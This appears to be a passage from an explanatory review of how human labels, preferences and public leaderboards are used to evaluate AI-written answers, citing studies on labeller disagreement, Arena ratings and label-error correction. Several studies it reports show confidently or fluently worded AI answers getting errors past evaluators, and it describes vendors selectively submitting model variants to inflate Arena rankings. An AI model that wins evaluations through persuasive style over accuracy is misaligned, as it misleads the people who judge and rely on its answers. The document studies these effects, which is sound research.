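Neither study can show how common the psychiatrists' frameworks are, because each framework was held by only one of three people. Other psychiatrists might combine the frameworks or hold different views. Agreement between labellers can also hide different standards. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators gave an answer the same score for different reasons: one thought it was outdated, another incomplete, and another off-topic.

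### Differences between subjects and tasks

Agreement can also depend on the subject. For the 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the overall figure of 71.4% agreement corresponds to 0.428 after correction for chance, but agreement varied by subject:

| Subject | Chance-corrected agreement | Approximate percent agreement |
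|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

The percentages in the last column assume that experts chose the left and right reports about equally often, which is likely because the order was random. The researchers attribute the pattern to law and science being easier to verify, and arts and daily life being more subjective. This is plausible, but the two reports in each pair may also have been closer in quality in some subjects than in others. The researchers deliberately kept pairs of strong reports, which made all the comparisons fairly hard. They also rotated the questions among 16 experts, so a report on the arts didn't necessarily go to someone who knew the field well.

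Even within one subject, people can disagree about the same material in one task and agree about it in another. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effects of the data, the labellers and the task. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 conversations, each with two possible AI replies. In one task, the students rated each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared the two replies and said which was better and by how much. The same two students judged each conversation in both tasks.

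Agreement was similar for ratings (weighted kappa 0.48) and preferences (0.43), but the students disagreed on largely different items in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores differed by at least three points. The sets of ambiguous items from the two tasks had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Individual students were also often inconsistent between tasks. They preferred the reply they had rated higher, or declared a tie both times, in only 60% of cases.

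Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task than on the data. However, no student did the same task twice, so some of the difference between tasks may just be inconsistency. With only two students per item, repeating the same task would probably have produced somewhat different disagreements. The students were not experts, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

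Their test of the labellers provides little evidence about differences between people, because it used language models instead of the students. The models were small, and the items they disagreed on were almost never the ones the students disagreed on.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Researchers can look for signs of each cause in a pilot:

| Likely cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and passing moods | Labellers contradict their own earlier labels | More labellers per answer |
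| Unclear criterion | Labellers describe different rules | A clearer criterion |
| Missing information | Labellers imagine different users or situations | A fuller question |
| Different values | Labellers are consistent and understand each other's reasons, but still disagree | Separate results for each view |

Giving each labeller some cases twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from labellers being inconsistent with themselves. Giving a small sample of cases to five or more people would show whether disputes usually involve a lone dissenter or a nearly even split. Both checks are much cheaper than adding labellers to the whole evaluation.

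Adding labellers helps most with random errors. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability of the boundaries score only from 0.087 to 0.223. By the standard formula, it would take about 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent under the guideline. Even then, the average would precisely measure what psychiatrists think overall but wouldn't settle whether A or C had the better standard.

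Clearer criteria can separate a factual disagreement from a disagreement about values. Labellers could record whether an answer says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, instead of rating boundaries from 1 to 5. A and C would probably agree on both facts. Someone would still have to decide which of these a good answer needs, but that decision would be visible in the guidelines. Discussion can help find gaps in the criteria, although Jafari and colleagues warn that too much of it may make experts conform.

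Real users often leave out details. If researchers add them to the question, they no longer test whether a system notices the gap and asks about it, which is one of the skills HealthBench measures. They could instead leave the question unchanged and give all the labellers, but not the system, the same short description of the user. Labellers could then judge whether the advice suits that person, but this might be unfair to a system that had no way of knowing the details.

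When labellers hold different values, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking them to state their approach before they start and keeping the ratings for each approach separate. Averaging can hide large disagreements, as it would with the boundaries scores. If a 3 counted as a pass, every answer would pass under A's standard and at most 8% under C's. The average pass rate would be about 54%, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgement.

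## What an overall preference measures

Each time labellers give an overall preference, they combine accuracy, clarity, completeness and anything else that mattered to them into one choice. If a system wins 60% of comparisons, we therefore can't conclude from the win rate alone that its answers are more accurate.

Suppose labellers compare systems A and B on 100 questions, with no ties allowed, and experts separately check which answers are correct.

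| Which answers are correct | Pairs | Pairs in which labellers prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 42 |
| Only A's | 10 | 8 |
| Only B's | 20 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 63 |

A wins 63% of comparisons, although only 70 of its answers are correct, compared with 80 of B's. Accuracy influences the labellers, who choose the correct answer in 20 of the 30 pairs that have exactly one. But most of A's lead comes from the 60 pairs in which both answers are correct, so it must be winning those for some other reason, such as clearer writing.

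### Studies from 2023

The earliest studies of this question used AI systems that are now obsolete, but the studies are mainly about how people read. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and history. These experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes. On average, they preferred answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 to popular human answers 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and law but 24.4% in history, although each field had only 10 or 15 of these questions.

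The researchers then analysed 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from WebGPT's labellers. Experts mentioned factual accuracy more than anything else, in 36 explanations, while WebGPT's labellers mentioned it in 20. But how easy the answer was to understand most often decided the choice, and it did so equally often in both groups.

The two groups are only roughly comparable. They judged different questions and systems. WebGPT's labellers could also skip the explanation, and when they gave one they wrote about a third as much as the other group, so they had fewer chances to mention accuracy.

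An answer can be preferred despite a serious gap. One expert compared two answers to the question of why people go bald on top but not at the sides. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer gave a single theory. The expert also pointed out that neither answer mentioned that baldness is mostly genetic.

Programmers can often test an answer by running the code, so errors should be easier for them to catch. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. The researchers then gave 12 people, 11 of them students, 20 minutes each to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from the site. Participants could run code and search the web, but could not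 look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

In 56 comparisons, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.8% of the time, and 77.3% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so if participants had seen all eight equally often and ignored correctness, 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. They preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times, so the difference between 62.5% and 77.3% is about three answers, which is too few to show whether errors made ChatGPT's answers less attractive.

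Participants' explanations of their choices are more informative. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, so they were trying to pick accurate answers. Participants still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, and seven said that ChatGPT's logical, readable explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer.

*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) found the opposite preference on questions from the same site. Its researchers chose ChatGPT's answer for 97 of 130 questions, often because it was clearer or covered more cases. The two results are compatible because the studies used different questions and judges, and ChatGPT had wrongly answered most of the questions that Kabir and colleagues' participants could see.

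A confident tone can hide errors even from people who are looking for them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with great confidence. The models wrote product descriptions, summaries and answers to "how to" questions. Crowd workers marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

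| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write confidently | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, and they knew what they were testing. Chance could explain why they found more errors in the confident answers than in the cautious ones, but it can't easily explain why they found errors in the confident answers at 11 times the rate the crowd workers did.

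Other crowd workers rated the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Ratings rose with perceived confidence (correlation 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more confident. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of fault lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. People can't penalise an error they haven't noticed, so this may not mean that they care little about facts.

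Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different question. Labellers marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Their low opinion of the answer probably affected their other ratings.

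Judging specific criteria can also influence the overall rating. Labellers who had first checked an answer for errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely than ratings from people who had not. WebGPT's seven-step procedure, which made labellers examine each claim before choosing, should therefore produce preferences that depend more on accuracy than a quick vote does.

### Preferences among research reports

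Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, published the most detailed recent test in March 2026. They wanted to know whether experts' overall preferences could show that a benchmark was measuring the right things. The benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, contains real users' questions about computer science, which AI systems answer with long reports that cite research papers. An automated grader gives each report four scores:

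- Answer recall: the share of the points needed for a good answer that the report covers.
- Answer relevance: the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision: the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall: the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The benchmark's overall score is the average of the four. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three reports at a time, using their own idea of overall quality. They covered 200 questions, which gave 600 pairwise comparisons, three per question. Two experts judged each comparison, and they agreed on 55.0% of them under a strict rule for ties.

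| System | Experts' ranking | Benchmark's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 system | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned ScholarQA-CS2 system | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Hwang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Tau was 0.40 for the ranking of systems and 0.25 for the ranking of individual reports. Elicit caused much of the mismatch. Without it, tau for the systems rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 when the researchers also used only comparisons on which the experts agreed. But a perfect match is less impressive when the system that fitted worst has been removed. The researchers had put all the reports into one format to reduce bias from style, and they suggest that experts may have ranked Elicit's reports lower partly because this format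 differed from the one Elicit intended.

Preferences are more useful for ranking systems than for judging single answers because random differences cancel out over many questions. Suppose a labeller picks the better system's answer 60% of the time. A single choice has a 40% chance of favouring the worse system, but over 100 independent questions the better system wins more than half of the comparisons about 97% of the time. A consistent influence, such as a format that readers dislike, doesn't cancel out however many questions there are.

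The experts' preferences had little to do with the benchmark's relevance score. The score matched the expert's preference, including ties, in only 34.5% of comparisons, and chance alone would give about a third because there were three possible outcomes (a win for either report or a tie). The figure was 47.3% for answer recall and about 42% for each citation score. The overall score, which averages these four scores, matched in 51.6% of comparisons, more than any one of them, which suggests that experts were weighing several qualities at once.

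A low figure could mean that experts don't care about relevance when they choose a report, or that the automated grader judges relevance badly. To separate these explanations, Hwang and colleagues had experts assess the reports on each criterion directly. The experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated how well the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. This doubled the evaluation time to about 90 minutes for three reports.

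The researchers did this with two levels of expertise. "Near experts" judged existing questions in or close to their own field, and "deep experts" judged questions they had written about their own research. The two groups were largely the same people. The table shows how often the benchmark's score for each criterion agreed with the experts' overall preference and with their direct judgement of that criterion.

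| Benchmark score | Near experts: preference | Near experts: direct judgement | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Asking directly helped most with relevance and recall, and hardly changed the result for citation precision. The automated grader was therefore better at judging relevance and recall than the preference data had suggested. An evaluator who relied on preferences alone might have discarded these two useful scores.

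The differences between near and deep experts are less certain. The benchmark's overall score matched near experts' preferences in 65.0% of 60 comparisons and deep experts' preferences in 57.3% of 75. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the automated grader's judgements are more like a near expert's, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. The deep experts also judged different questions, and another system had replaced Elicit.

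A follow-up gives somewhat better evidence that expertise matters. Experts reviewed 151 passages on which they and the automated grader had disagreed about relevance, and often saw the grader's reasons. Near experts and deep experts both kept their own label only 15% to 17% of the time. Near experts were more likely to switch to the grader's label, while deep experts more often said either label was defensible. People who know a subject less well may be easier to persuade, which matters if an evaluation shows labellers an AI's verdict before they give their own.

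The experts also differed in what they valued. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's preferences with that same expert's scores on the four criteria. One expert, called FancyFox, tended to prefer reports with high relevance and recall. Another, WoolyCat, gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. The experts also gave different weight to organisation, flow and background information, which the benchmark doesn't score. Each expert's profile is based on at most 30 comparisons, so the details are uncertain. Still, these differences may be one reason why two experts could agree about a report's strengths and rank it differently.

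### From votes to a ranking

Public voting sites collect preferences on a much larger scale. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. Its voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they meant and what they needed. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice.

Arena can't have voters compare every model with every other on the same questions, so it uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn scattered votes into one ranking. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the difference between two ratings determines how often one should beat the other:

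P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. A computer finds the ratings that make the votes people cast most likely.

The method can compare models that have never been judged against each other. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, the method multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C at 6 to 1. In points, A is about 120 ahead of B and B is about 191 ahead of C, so A is about 311 ahead of C.

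Only the differences between ratings matter, so the operators fix one model's rating and measure the others relative to it. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature, says sites prefer Bradley-Terry to the Elo system used in chess because Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once. Elo updates ratings after every game, so the order of the games can affect the result. To include ties, *SciArena* counts each vote twice and gives each side one win for a tie.

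The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number per AI model is enough to predict every match. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predicted. Bakshi and colleagues explain that voters compare nearly identical models on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to a company that wants to know how much its new version improves on the old one.

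Close rankings can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few could change which models came top. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its Arena data did not identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to like long answers with headings and bullet points. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to remove this effect from the ratings (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). They were responding to users who wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking.

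The adjustment adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in style. *RSI Arena*, which copied the method, uses each answer's length and its number of headings, list items and bold passages. Fitting the model estimates the ratings and each feature's effect on votes at the same time. The adjusted ratings predict which answer would win if both had the same style.

For example, suppose X beats Y in 60% of votes, but X's answers are usually longer. If the statistical model estimates that X would win only 52% of votes between answers of equal length and similar formatting, X's rating lead falls from about 70 points to 14.

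The effect of length can vary with the voters and the models. On *RSI Arena*, the estimated effect was 0.17 in one stage of voting and 0.39 in another, compared with 0.25 in the figures Arena published in 2024. The 0.17 estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The adjustment can penalise quality when better answers also tend to be longer. An answer may be longer because it addresses the second half of a question, and a model that regularly does this could lose credit for something voters were right to reward. The operators acknowledged a similar problem when they extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) warn that their analysis is observational and that a positive tone may be related to the quality of the answer.

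None of these adjustments measures accuracy. A short, plainly formatted answer that is confidently wrong can still win votes, and the adjusted rating will count those votes in full.

### The dispute over selective submission

In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused Arena of giving a few large companies an advantage. The study covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models, according to Cohere, an AI company whose researchers took part. The main complaint was that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. One company tested 27 versions privately before a release.

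Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each receive a rating with a random error of about 10 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is. A company that submits one version gets no such boost on average.

The critics also complained that Arena showed some companies' models more often, which gave those companies more data about what voters like. The critics had a stake in this, because they had submitted a model themselves and thought Arena was showing it too rarely. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes their statement that the study grew out of this experience.

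LMArena replied that any company may test several versions and that the bias from choosing the best one disappears quickly. It also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the critics and said it planned improvements.

The operators are right about bias that comes from luck. If the luckiest version starts with 3,000 votes and then receives 27,000 new ones, the early votes make up only a tenth of the total, and a 20-point error shrinks to about 2 points. But the 27 versions may also differ in how much they appeal to voters, perhaps because one is friendlier or more confident, and new votes won't remove that advantage. A company that picks the more appealing version has improved its model's appeal to Arena voters, but the model's answers may be no more accurate.

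### Votes and preferences on forums

Researchers can also infer preferences from votes cast on forums. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. At most about 4% came from direct comparisons, and the rest came from Reddit and Stack Exchange. If an answer has a higher score than an earlier answer to the same question, the dataset treats it as preferred, because it earned more votes in less time. Voters may not have compared the two answers, and some may have read only one.

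Jahan and colleagues used automated tools to score about 5,000 pairs of answers on nine criteria, then fitted a model that used the scores to predict which answer people had preferred. The larger a criterion's weight in the model, the more a higher score on it raised an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other scores held fixed.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
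| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

A criterion gets a low weight if the tool measures it badly or if both answers usually do well on it, so the low weight for facts doesn't show that people hardly care about them. The weight for relevance isn't good evidence that people dislike relevant answers either. A complete answer is normally relevant too, so once the model has taken completeness into account, the rest of the relevance score may mostly reflect quirks of the tool. Jahan and colleagues suggest that it gave high marks to long-winded answers. The model predicted the preferred answer only 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the nine scores left out much of what people valued.

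*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with real ones from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The researchers asked 100 people which answer seemed more likely to come from a human and which they would rather like or endorse. People picked the AI answer as the more human one in only 6.7% of 134 comparisons, but preferred it in 60.4% (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 68.3%). They often preferred the AI answer even though they could usually tell it was artificial. The researchers acknowledge that answering both questions together may have influenced people's choices, and neither question was about accuracy.

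The study also gives reason to doubt that forum votes and side-by-side preferences measure the same thing. Among 1.17 million real answers, those with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning. AI answers had plenty of explicit reasoning and still won most comparisons. But when the researchers rewrote AI answers to explain less, the win rate rose to 67.4%. This fits the pattern in the votes, although the difference could be due to chance.

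### The case for preferences

A person who asks a question wants an answer they can understand and use. If an accurate explanation of a tax rule is so dense that the reader fills in the form wrong, a clearer one is better, but an accuracy score doesn't measure that difference. Xu and colleagues point out that a main purpose of long answers is to explain something to a non-expert, so it makes sense that ease of understanding was so often decisive. On this view, a preference for the clearer of two correct answers is a sign that the evaluation is working.

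Preferences can also reflect qualities that nobody thought to include in the criteria. Hwang and colleagues' four scores left out organisation and flow, which mattered to some experts. A longer list would help, but someone would still have to decide how much each item counts, and the experts disagreed about that. An overall preference lets each person apply their own weights, which is appropriate if the aim is to find out what users will choose.

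This defence is weaker when readers would change their minds if they knew more. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study wanted correct answers and sometimes chose wrong ones because they hadn't spotted the errors. Their preferences accurately reflected which answer appealed to them after a few minutes of reading, but not which one they would have wanted after trying to use it.

Researchers can bring preferences closer to accuracy by defining what "better" means. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) had labellers compare answers with a reference that experts had checked. Labellers listed the key information in the reference, looked for it in each answer, and chose the answer that was more informative and complete, or declared a tie. Two labellers judged each pair, and their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.65. In Xu and colleagues' study, where experts applied their own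 standards, agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 across fields.

The instructions may have improved agreement partly by excluding qualities on which people differ. Fan and colleagues concentrated on facts and completeness because nearly all the answers were fluent. But fluent answers can still differ in how well they explain something. Under these instructions, two answers with the same facts would tie even if only one explained how those facts fit together.

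## From labels to a reported accuracy

Asking labellers directly whether an answer is correct avoids the problems of asking for an overall preference. But the reported accuracy still depends on how researchers combine the labels, whether they allow for labelling mistakes, and which answers they leave out.

### Combining three labellers' verdicts

Suppose three labellers each judge 100 answers as correct or incorrect. Seventy answers get three "correct" votes, 12 get two, 8 get one and 10 get none.

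| An answer counts as correct if | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three labellers pass it | 70% |
| At least two pass it | 82% |
| At least one passes it | 90% |

Averaging the labellers' individual pass rates gives a fourth figure, 80.7%, because they gave 242 passes out of a possible 300.

Requiring all three labellers to pass an answer makes sense if a bad answer could hurt someone, as with drug doses. Accepting a single pass makes sense if a question has several reasonable readings and each labeller had a different one in mind. A majority vote suits most other purposes.

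The accuracy reported under the strictest and most lenient rules also depends on the number of labellers. If each labeller independently passes a good answer 95% of the time, a group of three will unanimously pass 86% of good answers, but a group of five will unanimously pass only 77%. Under the strictest rule, adding two equally careful labellers would therefore lower the reported accuracy even if the answers stayed the same.

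### Allowing for labelling mistakes

Let p be the share of answers that are really good, s the share of good answers that labellers pass, and t the share of bad answers that they fail. Then:

observed accuracy = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

The first part is the good answers that labellers pass, and the second is the bad answers they pass. If p is 0.90, s is 0.95 and t is 0.70, the observed accuracy is 0.855 + 0.030, or 88.5%. This is close to the true 90% only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. In every 100 answers, labellers fail 4.5 good ones and pass 3 bad ones on average.

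With the same error rates, a system that is right half the time would score 62.5%, and a perfect system would score 95%. Labelling errors raise the scores of weak systems and lower those of strong ones. They also multiply the gap between any two systems by s + t − 1, which is 0.65 here, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 6.5.

Anyone who knows s and t can work backwards to the true accuracy:

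p = (observed accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.585 / 0.65, or 90%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. The correction also magnifies random error, so a margin of ±4 points becomes about ±6. It is also sensitive to mistakes in s and t. For example, wrongly setting s at 0.88 would give an accuracy of 101%.

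### Why the error rates are hard to know

To measure s and t, researchers need a set of answers whose true quality they know. They could ask experts to recheck 100 answers, but only about 10 of those would be bad. If the labellers had caught 7 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for t would run from about 0.35 to 0.93. At those two values, the formula gives true accuracies of 78% and 93%. The experts may also be wrong about some answers.

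Agreement between labellers can't replace this check. With the error rates above, two labellers who make their mistakes independently would agree on 87.25% of answers. But the same agreement and the same pass rate of 88.5% could also come from very different systems:

| True accuracy | Good answers passed (s) | Bad answers failed (t) | Observed accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 100% | 45% | 88.5% | 87% |
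| 90% | 95% | 70% | 88.5% | 87% |
| 95% | 93% | 100% | 88.5% | 87% |

With three or more labellers, a statistical model can in principle distinguish these cases, but only if the labellers' mistakes are unrelated. That is unlikely when an error is hard for anyone to spot.

A simpler approach is for experts to recheck random samples of the answers that labellers passed and those they failed. In the example, 96.6% of the passed answers and 39.1% of the failed ones are actually good, so the estimated accuracy is 0.885 × 0.966 + 0.115 × 0.391, or 90%. This calculation doesn't require s or t. Researchers would have to repeat the check for each system, because some systems' errors are harder to notice, as Hosking and colleagues found with confidently worded answers.

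Such a difference can give the less accurate system the higher score. Suppose labellers pass 95% of good answers from both systems. System A is 80% accurate and writes so confidently that they catch only half of its bad answers. System B is 85% accurate, and they catch 90% of its bad answers. A would score 86% and B 82%.

### Mistakes in side-by-side comparisons

Similar arithmetic applies to win rates. Suppose one answer in each pair is really better, and a labeller picks it with probability a. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². WebGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, which makes a about 0.84.

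If a system really has the better answer in 70% of pairs, labellers who are right 84% of the time will give it a win rate of 0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.16, or about 64%. A majority vote of three such labellers would be right about 93% of the time and give a win rate of 67%.

This calculation assumes that labellers are equally accurate on every pair, that their mistakes are unrelated and don't favour either system, and that there are no ties. WebGPT's 73% included half credit for some ties, so the result is only a rough guide. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of equal accuracy. Labellers would also agree 73% of the time if they were always right on 46% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest. Their accuracy would then be only 73%, and the 70% win rate would shrink to 59%.

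If labellers disagree because they want different things from an answer, there may be no right choice. A win rate of 64% would then need no correction, since it would only measure what people chose.

### Different labels, same ranking

Labels that are unreliable as a measure of accuracy can still show which system is better. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, examined this for TREC-8, TREC's first question-answering evaluation. TREC already evaluated search engines by having people judge whether documents were relevant, and the organisers wanted to know whether this method would also work for answers.

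Each system could return five responses to a question, in order of preference. It earned 1 point if the first response was correct, half a point if the first correct one came second, a third of a point if it came third, and so on. Three labellers judged the responses to each question. If a labeller rejected a vague first response but accepted the second, the system would earn half a point for that question instead of 1.

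Voorhees and Tice write that the labellers had legitimate differences of opinion about whether a response answered the question. The comparison between systems was still stable.

Two hypothetical panels, one lenient and one strict, show why this can happen. The lenient panel passes 98% of good answers and rejects 60% of bad ones, while the strict panel passes 85% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones.

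| True accuracy of the system | Lenient panel's score | Strict panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 77% |
| 80% | 86% | 69% |
| 70% | 81% | 61% |

Both panels rank the three systems correctly, because each panel applies its own standard equally to all of them. Their scores still differ by 15 to 20 points, because random errors largely cancel out over many questions but a difference in strictness doesn't.

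This is a problem when people compare scores from different evaluations. If the lenient panel judged the worst system last year and the strict panel judged the best one this year, the best system would score 77% and the worst 81%.

Reusing last year's labels would avoid the change of panel, but Voorhees and Tice explain why this is harder for answers than for documents. A document has an identifier, so the organisers can look up its old label whenever a new search engine returns it. A new system may word an answer in a way that nobody has judged, and someone then has to decide whether it means the same as an earlier answer. Today's answers are so long that almost every response has new wording.

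### When the ranking stops being informative

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, tested whether rankings were still stable for modern search systems. They relabelled a 2019 TREC collection with 43 queries from Bing's search logs. Systems had to find the most relevant passages for each query, and labellers graded passages on a four-point scale from "non-relevant" to "perfectly relevant". The systems ranked passages rather than writing answers, but labellers made a similar judgement about whether a text met the searcher's need.

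Eight academics who work on search did the new labelling, two to each query. Each judged about 1,125 passages on average, without seeing the original grades. Across the four pairs, chance-corrected agreement between the new labellers and the original ones was only 0.17 to 0.28. It rose to between 0.31 and 0.44 when the researchers merged the four grades into two.

Labellers disagreed partly because the queries came with no description of what the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about speech disorders, one labeller imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect their sibling. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types, and rejected almost every passage.

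Most systems nevertheless kept roughly the same place in the ranking, although their scores generally fell. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and rankings based on mixtures of old and new labels averaged 0.897, so about 95% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. Voorhees found a similar tau of 0.890 in an earlier study of news articles.

Some systems' ranks were not stable, and those that used large language models, or had learned from them, moved the most. For example, systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search dropped significantly. Parry and colleagues suggest that some newer systems may have adapted to the original labellers' interpretations. Developers often choose methods that do well on this popular collection and then train new systems to imitate them, so the original labellers' preferences can spread unintentionally.

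To find out how high a search system could reasonably score, the researchers ranked the passages by the new labellers' grades and scored that ranking against the original labels, as they would for a search system. They used nDCG@10, which is 1 if the top ten results are the best available and in the best order. Ranking by the new labellers' average grades scored 0.81, and the best systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. With only 43 queries, the confidence intervals overlap too much to tell whether the labellers or the systems did better.

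A system that scored 0.85 on this collection would match the original labels better than other competent people do. It might be a better search system, or it might have learned the first labellers' opinions, and the score can't distinguish the two. But this result concerns only the top of the list. When the researchers counted only passages that someone had judged, the labellers found 86% of the relevant ones in their first 100 results, compared with 67% for the best language-model systems.

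If two systems match one panel's labels on 91% and 93% of answers, but a second panel would agree with those labels on only 90%, the gap between the systems is weak evidence of which is better. Testing more questions would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show whose interpretation the higher-scoring system had matched.

### More questions or more labellers

With money for 300 labels, researchers could have three people judge 100 answers or one person judge each of 300. The random error in an average pass rate has two sources:

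variance = B / N + W / (N × K)

The variance of the average pass rate is B/N + W/(N × K), where N is the number of questions and K is the number of labellers per question. B is the variance in the answers' chances of passing, and W is the average variance between labellers judging the same answer. The total number of labels, N × K, is fixed, so the second term doesn't change. The first term shrinks as N grows, so the average is most precise with one label per answer.

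For the system with a true accuracy of 90% and an observed accuracy of 88.5%, the margin of error is about ±4.8 points with 100 questions and three labellers per question, and about ±3.6 points with 300 questions and one labeller per question. Both designs have the same bias because both estimate 88.5% rather than 90%. With only one labeller per question, researchers also can't measure agreement or take a majority vote, which is a good reason to have several people label at least part of the set.

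The best balance changes if the aim is to capture the range of people's opinions. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, investigated this with simulations based on five sets of human labels, including ratings of whether social media comments were toxic and whether chatbot conversations were safe. They created an ideal model whose labels followed the same pattern as people's, and a worse one with random noise added. They tested how many labels it took to detect the difference reliably, using between 100 and 50,000 labels in total and up to 500 labellers per item.

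For every set, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance. The designs that needed the fewest labels almost always had more than 10 labellers per item. The best design depended on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that adding items usually helps more when a model is tested on matching the majority's label, while adding labellers helps when it matters whether people were split 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. They think the usual one to five labellers per item are often too few.

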